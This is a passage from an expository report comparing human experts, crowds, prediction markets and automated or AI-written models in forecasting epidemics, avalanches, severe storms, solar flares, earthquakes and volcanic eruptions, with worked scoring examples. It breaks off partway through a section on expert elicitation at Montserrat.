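Prediction markets have been much less successful at forecasting epidemics than temperature. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared Polymarket's prices with FluSight's forecasts in 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations, from January to May 2026. The market did worse than roughly four-fifths of the individual models. The best mixture of the market and FluSight's ensemble gave the market no weight on two measures and 18 percent on a third, where including it barely improved the forecast. When Kalshi's temperature prices were combined with the best public forecast, the best mixture gave the prices about three-quarters of the weight.

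One reason is that little money was traded, only 15,000 to 25,000 dollars in an average week's flu market. The prices also contained plain mistakes. These markets were on the season's running total, which can only rise, yet in the first one traders put nearly 8 percent of the probability on totals below the figure already published. For measles, a simple statistical model of past case counts beat the market in every month from January to April 2026.

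Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over its whole life and argue that this favours the traders, who could react to later news. But that advantage applies only to prices set after the competing forecast was made. Any earlier prices were based on older data. The impossible totals don't depend on the timing, however, and they show that few careful traders were paying attention.

Metaculus, a platform that averages forecasts from volunteers and a few paid experts, also forecast the 2025–26 season in real time. Its monthly updates contain no scores, so its record is hard to judge. In mid-March, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026) put the peak rate of hospital admissions for RSV, a common respiratory virus, at 3.48 per 100,000 people, with a 50 percent range of 3.15 to 3.91. The forecasters thought the peak had come around 1 March. According to CDC's *2025-2026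 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the peak was 3.0, in the week ending 21 February. One miss outside a 50 percent range proves little, but it shows that forecasters can misjudge a peak more than three weeks after it has passed.

The CDC's own experts had mixed results with a longer-range forecast. In August 2025, they expected the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20 percent of the previous winter's, and it was 15 percent lower. They also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, but it fell by about half, from 4.2 to 2.0 per 100,000. The CDC suggests that a large summer wave may have left more people immune.

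In Europe, teams submit forecasts to RespiCast, a hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues (2026) scored the forecasts collected for 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. In most countries the ensemble beat both the individual models and a baseline that repeats the latest count. Its ranges were somewhat too narrow, and it did less well in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part or the data were late or noisy. The study did not include a human crowd, and it ended a season before the Metaculus forecasts, so it cannot show whether the ensemble or the crowd is better.

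### Models written by AI

AI systems now write epidemic models. *ERA*, a system from Google, uses a language model to write a forecasting program, scores the program on past data and then has the language model modify the most promising versions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 of ERA's strategies beat the CDC's COVID-19 hub ensemble over a three-week test period. Ten of them came from recombining existing models. Over the whole 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 25.9, against 29.1 for the ensemble, an improvement of 11 percent.

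ERA made those forecasts after the season was over, and the improvement came almost entirely from hindsight. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, point out that hospitals often report late, so the first published count for a week can be far from the final one. The hub's teams had to work from the first counts, while ERA used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much officials had later revised the last count before the forecast:

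| Revision of the last count | ERA's score relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble tied where the first count was nearly right. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the total difference between them, and in those nine, false counts had made the ensemble less accurate. Matching the ensemble is still a good result for a computer-written program.

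Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) then tested a revised system without hindsight in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, submitting its forecasts to the CDC's hubs every week during the 2025–26 season. The system combined many AI-written models instead of choosing one, and it matched or beat the official ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. Bracher and Funk confirm that it topped all three leaderboards. This is the strongest evidence so far that an automatic system can equal the combined work of dozens of research teams, but it covers one season, and Bracher and Funk caution that rankings can change a lot from year to year.

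Other AI systems have not yet been tested that way. *EpiEvolve* describes a language model that keeps notes on its past errors and consults them for each new forecast of hospital trends. In a replay of the COVID-19 pandemic, it recovered faster than its competitors after a new variant changed the trend. But the language model may have read about those waves in its training data, which would be another kind of hindsight. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents AI agents that build an epidemic model and write up the results for about $1.57 a study. Human experts and another AI judged the write-ups, but the evaluation did not measure forecast accuracy.

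### Why turning points defeat everyone

Continuing the trend is the right forecast in most weeks, and a forecaster who abandons it too readily will score worse over time. The best response to a possible turn is usually a wider range. In the earlier example, 10,000 weekly cases become 16,700 if behaviour stays the same and 7,400 if it changes. One forecaster might give an 80 percent range of 15,000 to 18,500, and another 7,000 to 18,500. If the trend continues, their interval scores, where lower is better, are 3,500 and 11,500. If it turns, they are 79,500 and 11,500. The wide range has the better expected score once the chance of a turn exceeds about 10.5 percent.

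People can probably judge whether the chance of a lockdown is above one in ten. A renewal model with a constant reproduction number can only allow for that chance by widening its range every week, even in quiet ones. The German and Polish volunteers did not use this advantage, since their ranges were narrower than any model's. They did better by moving their central estimates after the lockdown was public. Asking forecasters for the probability of a policy change, and using a model to work out the consequences, might make better use of both.

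Modellers could also include behaviour in their models, for instance by letting the reproduction number fall as hospital admissions rise. They would then have to estimate how strongly people react, and the reaction to the same number of admissions may well be weaker in a third wave than in the first. One epidemic provides only a few waves for estimating this. Immunity and school holidays also cause turning points in an epidemic, but holidays are easier to model because their dates are known in advance.

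### What a decisive study would need

People and models would have to submit forecasts by the same deadline, using a frozen copy of the data available that day. Bracher and Funk's result shows how much corrected data can distort a comparison. The study would also need one group of volunteers who see the hub ensemble, to test whether judgement improves on the best models, and another who do not, to test how well people forecast without them.

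Choosing which weeks count as turning points is harder. If researchers choose them after the outcome is known and score only the weeks around a peak, a forecaster who predicts a peak every week will score well. They should instead choose weeks using events known beforehand, such as an announced restriction, the start of a school holiday or the arrival of a new variant. That would include the occasions when people expected a turn and none came. The researchers should also decide in advance whether to score forecasts on the ordinary or the log scale, since that choice reversed the UK result.

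The largest obstacle to comparing crowds with model ensembles is the small number of epidemics. Suppose a crowd's true advantage over the ensemble is 10 percent, and the measured advantage varies from wave to wave with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. It would take 36 independent waves for the average advantage to reach two standard errors from zero. With flu, COVID-19 and RSV each peaking about once a year, a single country would need about 12 years. A study could finish sooner if it ran in many countries at once, as RespiCast already does for models, although neighbouring countries often share a wave, so their results would not be fully independent.

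## Do experts add to automated forecasts of avalanches, severe storms and solar flares?

Experts improve on automated forecasts of these three hazards, but usually only slightly and mostly at short range. In the Swiss Alps, the official avalanche forecast was slightly better than three models whose output the forecasters had read. US forecasters of severe storms did a little better than a machine-learning model one day ahead, but worse from the second day on. Official US forecasts of solar flares have been only slightly better than an average of simple rules.

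Forecasters of all three hazards must judge conditions that instruments mostly cannot detect, such as a weak layer under the snow, air about to spin faster inside a thundercloud, or strain in the Sun's magnetic field. They work to a deadline, with model output available. For avalanches and storms, the outcome is also partly unknown, because nobody records every avalanche or all the hail that falls on empty fields.

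### How the Swiss models work

A slab avalanche starts when a weak layer of snow breaks beneath a more solid one. The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research, which issues the Swiss forecast, rates the danger from 1 (low) to 5 (very high) and divides the levels above 1 into sub-levels. Its models use measurements from 142 automatic weather stations in the Alps. From these, a mechanistic model called SNOWPACK calculates how the snow layers at each station build up and change, both on flat ground and on imaginary 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west. For predictions up to 27 hours ahead, SNOWPACK uses a weather model's forecast instead of the measurements.

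Three learned models then turn the simulated layers into probabilities:

- The danger-level model learned from past official danger levels that experts had checked. It estimates how likely each of the four lowest levels is.
- The instability model examines six properties of each layer and the slab above it, and estimates the chance that a person could set it off. The least stable layer decides the result for the slope.
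- The natural-avalanche model estimates the chance of an avalanche that nobody triggers. It gives half its weight to the instability result and a quarter each to the new snow of the past day and the past three days.

A computer estimates the values between stations, allowing for elevation, and maps them. The forecasters meet at 15:00 and use these maps, reports from about 80 observers and their own knowledge of the winter's snow to prepare the next day's forecast, which they publish at 17:00.

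### Models against the official avalanche forecast

*Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of forecast over the three winters from 2022–23 to 2024–25. It used archived predictions that the models had produced by 15:00 for noon the next day. Observers and the public reported 2,977 natural slab avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people, but each comparison used somewhat fewer because the model archives had gaps.

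Their measure needs no record of quiet slopes. They picked 709 points at random in avalanche terrain and looked up the forecast for each one every day, to find how common each level of danger was. For each level $i$ they then calculated an event ratio,

$$R_i = \frac{\text{avalanches at level } i}{\text{reference points at level } i}$$

Suppose 300,000 reference values and 60 avalanches fall in one level, and 100,000 values and 44 avalanches in the next. The ratios are 0.00020 and 0.00044, so the avalanche rate is 2.2 times higher at the second level. A forecast that separates dangerous from safe conditions well has a large increase in the avalanche rate between levels. The team sorted the models' probabilities into groups of matching size to give the models the same number of levels as the official forecast.

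For natural avalanches, the official forecast had a typical step of 2.20 to 2.26, depending on which model's cases were used. The typical step was 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. For human-triggered avalanches, the official forecast had steps of 1.53 to 1.67, and the two models tested had steps of 1.46 and 1.48.

Techel and colleagues report that most of these differences were statistically significant, but not the one between the official forecast and the natural-avalanche model. The test probably overstates the certainty. The team resampled the data 100 times and compared the two sets of 100 results, and with enough resamples even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Natural avalanches also come in bursts after heavy snowfall, so the 2,977 avalanches represent far fewer independent episodes.

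The forecasters had seen the models' output, and they also had reports of recent avalanches and snow-pit results that the models lacked, so a small lead is a modest result for them. However, the danger-level model was trained on earlier forecasters' ratings, so some of its skill comes from them. The natural-avalanche model was trained on recorded avalanches instead, and it came at least as close to the official forecast by this measure.

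### Slopes where nobody saw an avalanche

Most scores in weather forecasting require a record of when an event did not happen. If the forecast is "high danger" and nobody reports an avalanche, there may have been none, or cloud may have hidden the slopes all day. A Brier score would treat both cases as false alarms.

The event ratio avoids part of this problem. If observers report a share $r_i$ of the avalanches at level $i$, the measured step is the true step multiplied by $r_{i+1}/r_i$. A share that is the same at both levels cancels, even if it is only a tenth. But if observers see 40 percent of avalanches in fair weather at the lower level and 20 percent during storms at the higher one, a true step of 2.2 would look like 1.1. This error would affect the models and the official forecast about equally when they agree about which days are dangerous, which is most of the time.

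A second difficulty with human-triggered avalanches is that they happen only where people go. The official forecast's event ratio fell at level 4 (high), probably because skiers who had read it stayed at home. Skiers could not read the models' output, so the official forecast may have lowered its own score by keeping them off the slopes, as a frightening epidemic projection can by making people more careful.

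Better records should help. *Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations* (2026) used satellite radar, which works through cloud, to map avalanche debris across Norway and parts of Sweden. A machine-learning model using SNOWPACK simulations followed the broad changes in activity but underestimated the peaks. The team trained it only once and had no unused winter for a final test. Satellites also miss some avalanches, depending on their size and wetness, and cannot show whether a slope that nobody skied would have failed under a skier. GPS tracks of ski tours are the best record so far of slopes that people crossed safely.

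### Severe storms one to eight days ahead

The US Storm Prediction Center issues outlooks that give the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of any point in the country during a 24-hour period. Severe weather means a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or thunderstorm gusts of at least 58 mph. Forecasters draw the outlook as contours on a map and may use only certain probabilities, such as 5, 15 and 30 percent.

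Hill, Herman and Schumacher (2020), in *Forecasting Severe Weather with Random Forests*, built an automated alternative to expert forecasts. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by a series of questions, such as whether the wind changes sharply with height, until it reaches a group of similar cases. The tree's forecast is the share of that group in which severe weather occurred, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees. Hill and colleagues trained the forests on nine years of past runs of a global weather ensemble and tested them on outlooks from April 2012 to December 2016.

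Skill here compares Brier scores, and the baseline is the usual frequency of severe weather for the place and date. These are the differences from the Center's own outlooks, in percentage points:

| Outlook | Random forest | Weighted blend of forest and Center |
|---|---|---|
| Hail, day 1 | slightly worse | 6.1 better |
| Wind, day 1 | slightly worse | 5.3 better |
| Any severe weather, day 2 | 4.3 better | 4.4 better |
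| Any severe weather, day 3 | 4.5 better | 4.8 better |

On day 1 the forecasters did a little better than the forest, and the blend beat both, so each source had information that the other lacked. On days 2 and 3 the blend was no better than the forest alone. In terms of the regression for $\beta$, the forecasters' departure from the forest deserved meaningful weight on day 1 and almost none on days 2 and 3.

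The forecasters probably led on day 1 because they also had fine-grid models that simulate individual thunderstorms, which were mostly unavailable for later days. The forest had only the coarse global ensemble. The Center's lead in hail and wind came mainly in July, when storms depend most on small-scale processes that a coarse grid can't show. If this explanation is right, the lead should shrink once the forest gets the finer models too. *Generating Ensemble-Derived Next-Day Probabilistic Severe Weather Forecasts with Machine Learning* gives some support to this. Its random forests, which used two fine-grid ensembles from 2015 to 2017, compared favourably with the Center's day 1 outlooks, especially in autumn. Forecasters may still notice things that a forest misses. In a student paper, McCloskey found signs that they add value by weighing variables other than the strength of the simulated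 storms, while the forest adds value by calibrating the probabilities.

Hill, Schumacher and Jirak (2022), in *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts*, extended the comparison to days 4 to 8, using real-time forecasts from October 2020 to April 2022. The random forests were clearly better than the Storm Prediction Center's forecasters on days 4 and 5. On days 6 to 8, neither did much better than a forecast based on historical frequencies when both used only the Center's probability contours.

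Those contours explain part of the forecasters' loss. At this range the Center draws only 15 and 30 percent lines, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is 8 percent has to leave the map blank. The Center drew few lines, which were skilful and mostly well calibrated, while the forests produced many more. When the team let the forests use a 5 percent line as well, their skill on day 4 rose above 7 percent and stayed above zero even on day 8. The test did not measure whether forecasters would improve with a 5 percent line, and it included only one spring, the main storm season.

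Storm records have gaps like those in avalanche records. Shank and Hill, in *Assessing Machine Learning Probabilistic Forecast Utility for Severe Weather Forecasting*, note that storm reports are more common in densely populated areas. A correct hail forecast counts as a false alarm if nobody reports the hail, so *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) concludes that its scores probably understate the models' true skill. The bias may also favor a learned model over a human forecaster, because the random forests had each point's latitude and longitude among their inputs and could learn where people tend to report storms as well as where storms occur.

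### Tornado warnings

Unlike an outlook, a tornado warning requires a forecaster at a local office to watch the radar and decide within minutes whether a particular storm will produce a tornado. Warnings are measured by their detection rate, the share of tornadoes that had a warning, and their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado.

Forecasters can trade a higher detection rate for a lower false-alarm ratio, or the reverse, without knowing anything more about the hazard. Suppose 30 of 100 rotating storms produce tornadoes. A forecaster who warns on 60 storms and catches 24 tornadoes has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm ratio of 60 percent. Warning only on the 40 most threatening storms might catch 20 tornadoes, which would lower the false-alarm ratio to 50 percent and the detection rate to 67 percent.

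Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Kaufman et al. (2025) report that the average warning time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016, and that detection also fell, as the Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Commerce, the Weather Service's parent department, found that the Weather Service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and warning time. The average warning time was still about 15 minutes in January 2026, according to Lynch (2026).

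Forecasters need better information to improve both figures at once. The National Severe Storms Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built the Warn-on-Forecast System to provide it. The system uses an ensemble of 18 runs on a 3-kilometre grid, takes in new radar and satellite data every 15 minutes, and forecasts individual storms up to six hours ahead.

Gallo, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *WoFS and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested what the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) adds to forecasts. On 23 days in May and June 2021, one group of meteorologists forecast with the system and another without it. Both groups had radar and the other models, and both drew hourly probabilities of tornadoes, hail and wind one to three hours ahead. At high probabilities, the group with the system detected more events and raised fewer false alarms. Participants also rated that group's forecasts higher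 the next day, but this is weaker evidence because they were judging forecasts from their own experiment.

Nobody had to issue a warning from those outlooks. In *Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations* (Wilson, Burke and colleagues, 2024), 16 forecasters worked through simulated storm days with the system. They saw many uses for it, but no comparison group worked without it, so the study can't show how much it improves warnings. The closest test of warnings, by Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, instead varied how often the radar updated. Pairs of forecasters replayed the same storm, and those whose radar updated every 43 seconds gave 11 to 18 minutes' notice of the tornado, compared with 0 to 6 minutes for those who waited four and a half minutes between scans. Fresher data alone made a large difference, though the experiment used only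 one storm.

The Weather Service began using the storm system as a demonstration in 2025. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026) describes a strong tornado in Carter County, Missouri, that March. Forecasters who had the system's output alerted local emergency crews more than two hours ahead. The laboratory chose a success to report, and an early alert to emergency crews is easier to give than a public warning because a false alarm does less harm.

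Machine learning models are now also applied to the storm forecasting system's output. The 2020 calibration study trained several to predict which simulated storms would lead to reports of tornadoes, hail or severe wind. Up to two and a half hours ahead, the models distinguished dangerous storms from harmless ones well, though their tornado probabilities were less reliable than those for hail and wind. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) found that such models had skill two to six hours ahead. Both studies compared the models with a simpler forecast based on rotation in the simulated storms, which is easier to beat than an experienced forecaster.

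### Solar flares

A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio and radar on the sunlit side of the Earth. Astronomers class strong flares as M and those ten times stronger as X. Satellites measure the Sun's X-rays continuously, so a day without a recorded flare was a quiet day. This largely removes the problem of scoring forecasts against incomplete records, which affects avalanches and hail.

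The US Space Weather Prediction Center starts its solar flare forecasts with a formula. It sorts each group of sunspots by shape and looks up how often groups of that class have flared. Forecasters then adjust the probability for how the group is changing and combine the groups into one forecast for the whole Sun. Temperature forecasters similarly start from MOS and then apply their judgement.

Early comparisons of flare forecasts favoured human forecasters. *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017) found that the British centre's edited forecasts beat the simple statistical output they started from. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* (2019) compared forecasts edited by people in Britain, Japan and Belgium with automatic ones from around the world. Its companion, *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. III* (2019), concluded that no automatic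 method yet effectively captured what the forecasters contributed. Part of the forecasters' advantage may come from the scoring, which penalised some automatic methods for issuing nothing when their data failed, whereas a forecaster on duty can always give a number. The 2019 comparison also covered only 2016 and 2017, when the Sun was fairly quiet.

A much longer record looks worse for the forecasters. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, scored 9,828 days of official US forecasts. M-class flares occurred on 20.6 percent of the days and X-class flares on 2.6 percent. The competitors included persistence, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and an average of persistence with simple statistical models based on the number of sunspots and the time since the last flare. These are the results one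 day ahead:

| Forecast | Brier, M | Ranking, M | Success index, M | Brier, X | Ranking, X | Success index, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Average of simple methods | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The ranking score is the chance that a forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen flare day than to a randomly chosen quiet day. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The success index is the critical success index used for rapidly strengthening hurricanes.

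Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official flare forecasts do not outperform simple baselines such as persistence, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today. They base this on the success index and similar scores, which first convert each probability to a yes or a no. Counting anything from 50 percent up as a yes penalizes forecasters of rare events. Even on the day after an X-class flare, the chance of another is only about 20 percent, so a forecaster who reports honest probabilities would rarely reach 50 percent. Persistence predicts another flare after every X-class flare, which gives it a better success index even though it is wrong about four times in five.

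They also treat a low best threshold as a sign of bad calibration, and this is a mistake. They chose the threshold that gives the largest gap between the detection rate and the share of quiet days with a false alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of days with a flare, calling a flare on a day with probability $p$ widens that gap when

$$\frac{p}{\pi} > \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \pi$$

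The best threshold for a well-calibrated forecast is the usual frequency of flares. The study found a best threshold of 20 percent for M-class flares, almost exactly their frequency. For X-class flares, which have a frequency of 2.6 percent, it found 5 percent, the lowest value above that which the centre's forecasters can issue.

The official forecast has the best Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities, for both classes. A constant forecast of 20.6 percent for M-class flares would have scored about 0.16. The official forecast reduced that error by roughly a third, and the average of simple methods reduced it by about a quarter. For X-class flares, a constant forecast of zero percent would have scored 0.026, and the scores are rounded too coarsely to show how much better the official forecast was.

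The study's criticism is still partly right. When forecasters gave an 80 percent chance of an M-class flare three days ahead, one occurred about 60 percent of the time, and their higher probabilities for X-class flares were too high at every lead time. Forecasters also beat the average by only one point in Brier score, a small gain for trained staff when that average includes some very poor methods. Camporeale and Berger would like the centre to adopt modern machine-learning models and have forecasters interpret a combination of several, but they did not test such a system.

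### Where the forecasters' lead comes from

In all three cases, the forecasters' lead over the competing model seems to come from information the model lacked. Swiss forecasters had fresh avalanche reports, the Storm Prediction Center had finer-resolution models for its first-day forecasts, and flare forecasters had watched how each sunspot group was developing. Hurricane forecasters have a similar lead in spotting rapid intensification. Experience probably matters less than it does in rain forecasting. Kahneman and Klein list quick, clear feedback among the conditions for reliable intuition, and avalanche forecasters seldom learn what happened on most slopes.

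This kind of lead should shrink when engineers give the model the information it lacks, and the day 1 storm outlooks offer some support for that. For avalanches, Techel and colleagues want models to take in automatic avalanche detections as they happen, which would remove one of the forecasters' main advantages. Forecasters would then have an advantage only in rare situations with no counterpart in the training data, and three winters is too short a period to measure it.

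Forecasts made by people who had not seen the models would show how much of the official forecast's skill comes from the models. Something close to this test is already possible for severe storms, because Storm Prediction Center forecasters began looking at the random forests only in early 2022. Before then, blending the random forests' forecasts with the center's day 1 outlooks improved hail and wind forecasts by five or six points. If forecasters have used the random forests well since, the same blend should now add much less. If it adds as much as before, they are ignoring the random forests, and a formula should combine the two forecasts.

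No agency could reasonably withhold model guidance from the person issuing a public warning, but the Swiss institute could ask each forecaster to record a danger level before opening the model maps and again afterwards. Scoring both levels against later avalanches would measure forecasters' unaided skill and show whether they move towards the models on the right days. Even with 130 days a winter, a clear answer would take several years because few days are dangerous.

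Researchers have hardly tested crowds on these hazards. The closest test was the 2021 storm experiment, in which Gallo and colleagues averaged the forecasts of participants other than the chosen Weather Service forecasters. The individual experts generally did better than that average, although they forecast severe weather too often. Everyone in this crowd was a meteorologist or a weather researcher looking at much the same data, so their errors were probably too similar for averaging to help much.

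A betting market would suit solar flares better than avalanches. Satellite data would settle a contract on an X-class flare beyond dispute, and no trader can cause a flare. Settling an avalanche contract would depend on whether anybody saw the slope, and a trader could trigger the avalanche by skiing there.

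## What works when events are rare: earthquakes and volcanoes

Seismologists can forecast aftershocks well with statistical models because one large earthquake sets off hundreds of smaller ones, which provide data to fit the models. Volcanologists have far fewer events to work with. They forecast eruptions using experts' probabilities or physical thresholds, such as the volume of magma that has collected underground, but the track records of both methods are too short to show which works better.

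Neither models nor experts have their usual advantages in forecasting earthquakes. A weather model starts from thousands of recent measurements, but nobody can measure the stress on a fault ten kilometres down. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) concludes that exact prediction is out of reach, since a model would have to reproduce every complex process that leads to a rupture. Experts lack the practice with quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition, because a seismologist may see only one or two damaging earthquakes at home in a career.

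### How aftershocks die away

The rate of aftershocks falls in a regular way after a large earthquake, the mainshock. The number per day, $t$ days later, is

$$n(t) = \frac{K}{(t+c)^p}$$

where $K$ measures how many aftershocks the mainshock produces, $c$ is a short delay and $p$, usually near 1, sets the speed of the decline. With $K = 100$, $c = 0.1$ day and $p = 1$, the formula gives about 240 aftershocks in the first day and about 9 in the day that starts ten days later.

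Seismologists use these counts to estimate the chance of a large earthquake, since earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. If the 240 aftershocks are those of magnitude 3 or more, the expected number of magnitude 6 or more is 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of at least one. Ten days later, the daily chance is 0.9 percent.

Real sequences fade less smoothly, because a strong aftershock triggers its own. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, lets every earthquake trigger others:

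$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \frac{K\,10^{\alpha(M_i - M_0)}}{(t-t_i+c)^p}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate, $M_i$ is the magnitude of earthquake $i$ and $M_0$ is that of the mainshock. The sum over past earthquakes resembles the sum over past infections in the renewal equation. If $\alpha$ is 1, an aftershock one magnitude smaller than the mainshock triggers a tenth as many earthquakes. If such an aftershock strikes on the tenth day of the example, the number of earthquakes expected over the next day rises from 9 to 33. The full model also spreads the triggered earthquakes over the surrounding area. It is the basis for operational forecasts such as UCERF3-ETAS for California.

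### Statistics against stress

Mechanistic models start from the stress that an earthquake transfers to nearby faults. The change that brings a fault closer to slipping is

$$\Delta C = \Delta\tau - \mu'\,\Delta\sigma$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the change in the force per area pushing the fault to slide, $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in the pressure clamping it shut and $\mu'$ is its friction. If the push rises by 0.1 megapascals, the clamping falls by 0.05 and the friction is 0.4, the fault is 0.12 megapascals closer to failure. Friction laws from laboratory experiments then convert the stress change into an earthquake rate.

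*Importance of direct and indirect triggered seismicity* shows that this approach can miss aftershocks triggered by other aftershocks. Suppose each earthquake directly triggers 0.8 others on average. If a mainshock directly triggers 100 aftershocks, those trigger 80 more, those 80 trigger another 64, and so on, for a total of 500. The mainshock's own stress change accounts for only the first 100, so a calculation based on that change alone leaves out four-fifths of the aftershocks.

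Tests of these models are unusually strict. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), a working group founded in 2001 asked seismologists for competing forecasts, hoping to learn more from competition than from a single consensus model. Each team stated how many earthquakes it expected in each of many boxes, defined by place, time and magnitude. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) now runs such contests worldwide. It scores a model only on earthquakes that happen after the team submits it. According to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), CSEP also keeps the original forecasts so that anyone can rerun the contest with new tests.

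A common way to compare models A and B is the average gain per earthquake,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\lambda_A(i)}{\lambda_B(i)} - \frac{\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B}{N}$$

where $\lambda_A(i)$ is the number that A expected in the box where earthquake $i$ struck and $\Lambda_A$ is its total over all boxes. If both expected the same total and A always gave twice as many to the boxes that were hit, $G$ is 0.69. The last term penalises a model that raises its forecast everywhere.

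CSEP also tests each model on its own. *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence* (2023) describes how a model simulates many possible sets of earthquakes, and the tests compare their number, magnitudes and locations with those of the real set. If nearly all of a model's simulated weeks contain between 5 and 30 earthquakes and 60 actually occur, the model fails the number test.

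Stress-based forecasts seldom beat ETAS in prospective tests, according to *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026). The best evidence for stress-based forecasts comes from the 2010–12 earthquakes around Canterbury, New Zealand, where a comparison of fourteen models gave "some encouragement for a physical basis", in the words of *No Significant Effect of Coulomb Stress on the Gutenberg-Richter Law* (2018). Hybrid models use a statistical model to predict the number of aftershocks and the stress change to predict where they occur. *Question-driven ensembles of flexible ETAS models* (2022) reports that hybrids did about as well in Canterbury as full stress models, with less computing.

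Researchers ran the Canterbury test after the earthquake sequence was over. They gave each model only the data from before each forecast, but the modellers could already know how the sequence had developed. The test also covered only one sequence. Still, it suggests that stress is more useful for forecasting where aftershocks will strike than how many there will be.

People do not enter these contests, since nobody could fill in thousands of boxes by hand. They instead use their judgement to combine models. The long-term California forecast underlying UCERF3-ETAS averages many alternative assumptions about the state's faults, which its working group weighted by expert judgement. Those weights matter most for the largest ruptures, which happen too rarely to test them. In Italy, CSEP began an experiment in August 2009 with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years, and *Retrospective Evaluation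 of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes the trade-off between getting robust results and getting them soon.

Even a forecast that does best in such a test may give officials little to act on. If a damaging earthquake has a 1 in 10,000 chance on an ordinary day and a cluster of small shocks multiplies that by 100, the chance is still only 1 percent.

### Weighting the volcano experts

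Volcanologists often lack even a statistical model, so some have formalised the use of judgement. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, an organiser first asks each expert test questions from the same field, to which only the organiser knows the answers. Experts answer each question with a low, a middle and a high number, meant as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Over many questions, the true answers should fall below the low number 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle numbers 45 percent, between the middle and high numbers 45 percent, and above the high number 5 percent. If $p_i$ are these ideal shares and $s_i$ the expert's actual ones over $N$ questions, the calibration score is

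$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With 20 questions, an expert scores 1 if one answer falls below the range, nine fall in each middle part and one falls above. An expert whose ranges miss eight answers, four on each side, scores 0.006. The organiser multiplies the calibration score by a score that rewards narrow ranges, uses the product as the expert's weight, and averages the experts' distributions. Narrow ranges rarely make up for bad calibration, because the calibration score varies far more.

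The weights can change a result a great deal. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) describes a study of deaths in Kuwait from the first Gulf War, in which six experts' best estimates ran from 13 to 2,874. Equal weights gave a combined estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90 percent range of 18 to 400. Cooke's weights gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. Nobody knows the true number, so the narrower range may be an improvement or false confidence. A UN commission refused the evidence as "not actual data".

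### Montserrat

Cooke's method had its longest trial on Montserrat, the Caribbean island where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. Willy Aspinall, who ran the elicitations, traces the use of a formal procedure to the 1976 crisis on nearby Guadeloupe, when the authorities ordered a mass evacuation that is still controversial. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) drew on a March 1997 elicitation of five scientists in Britain and ten on the island. That June, a flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the zone the authorities had closed.

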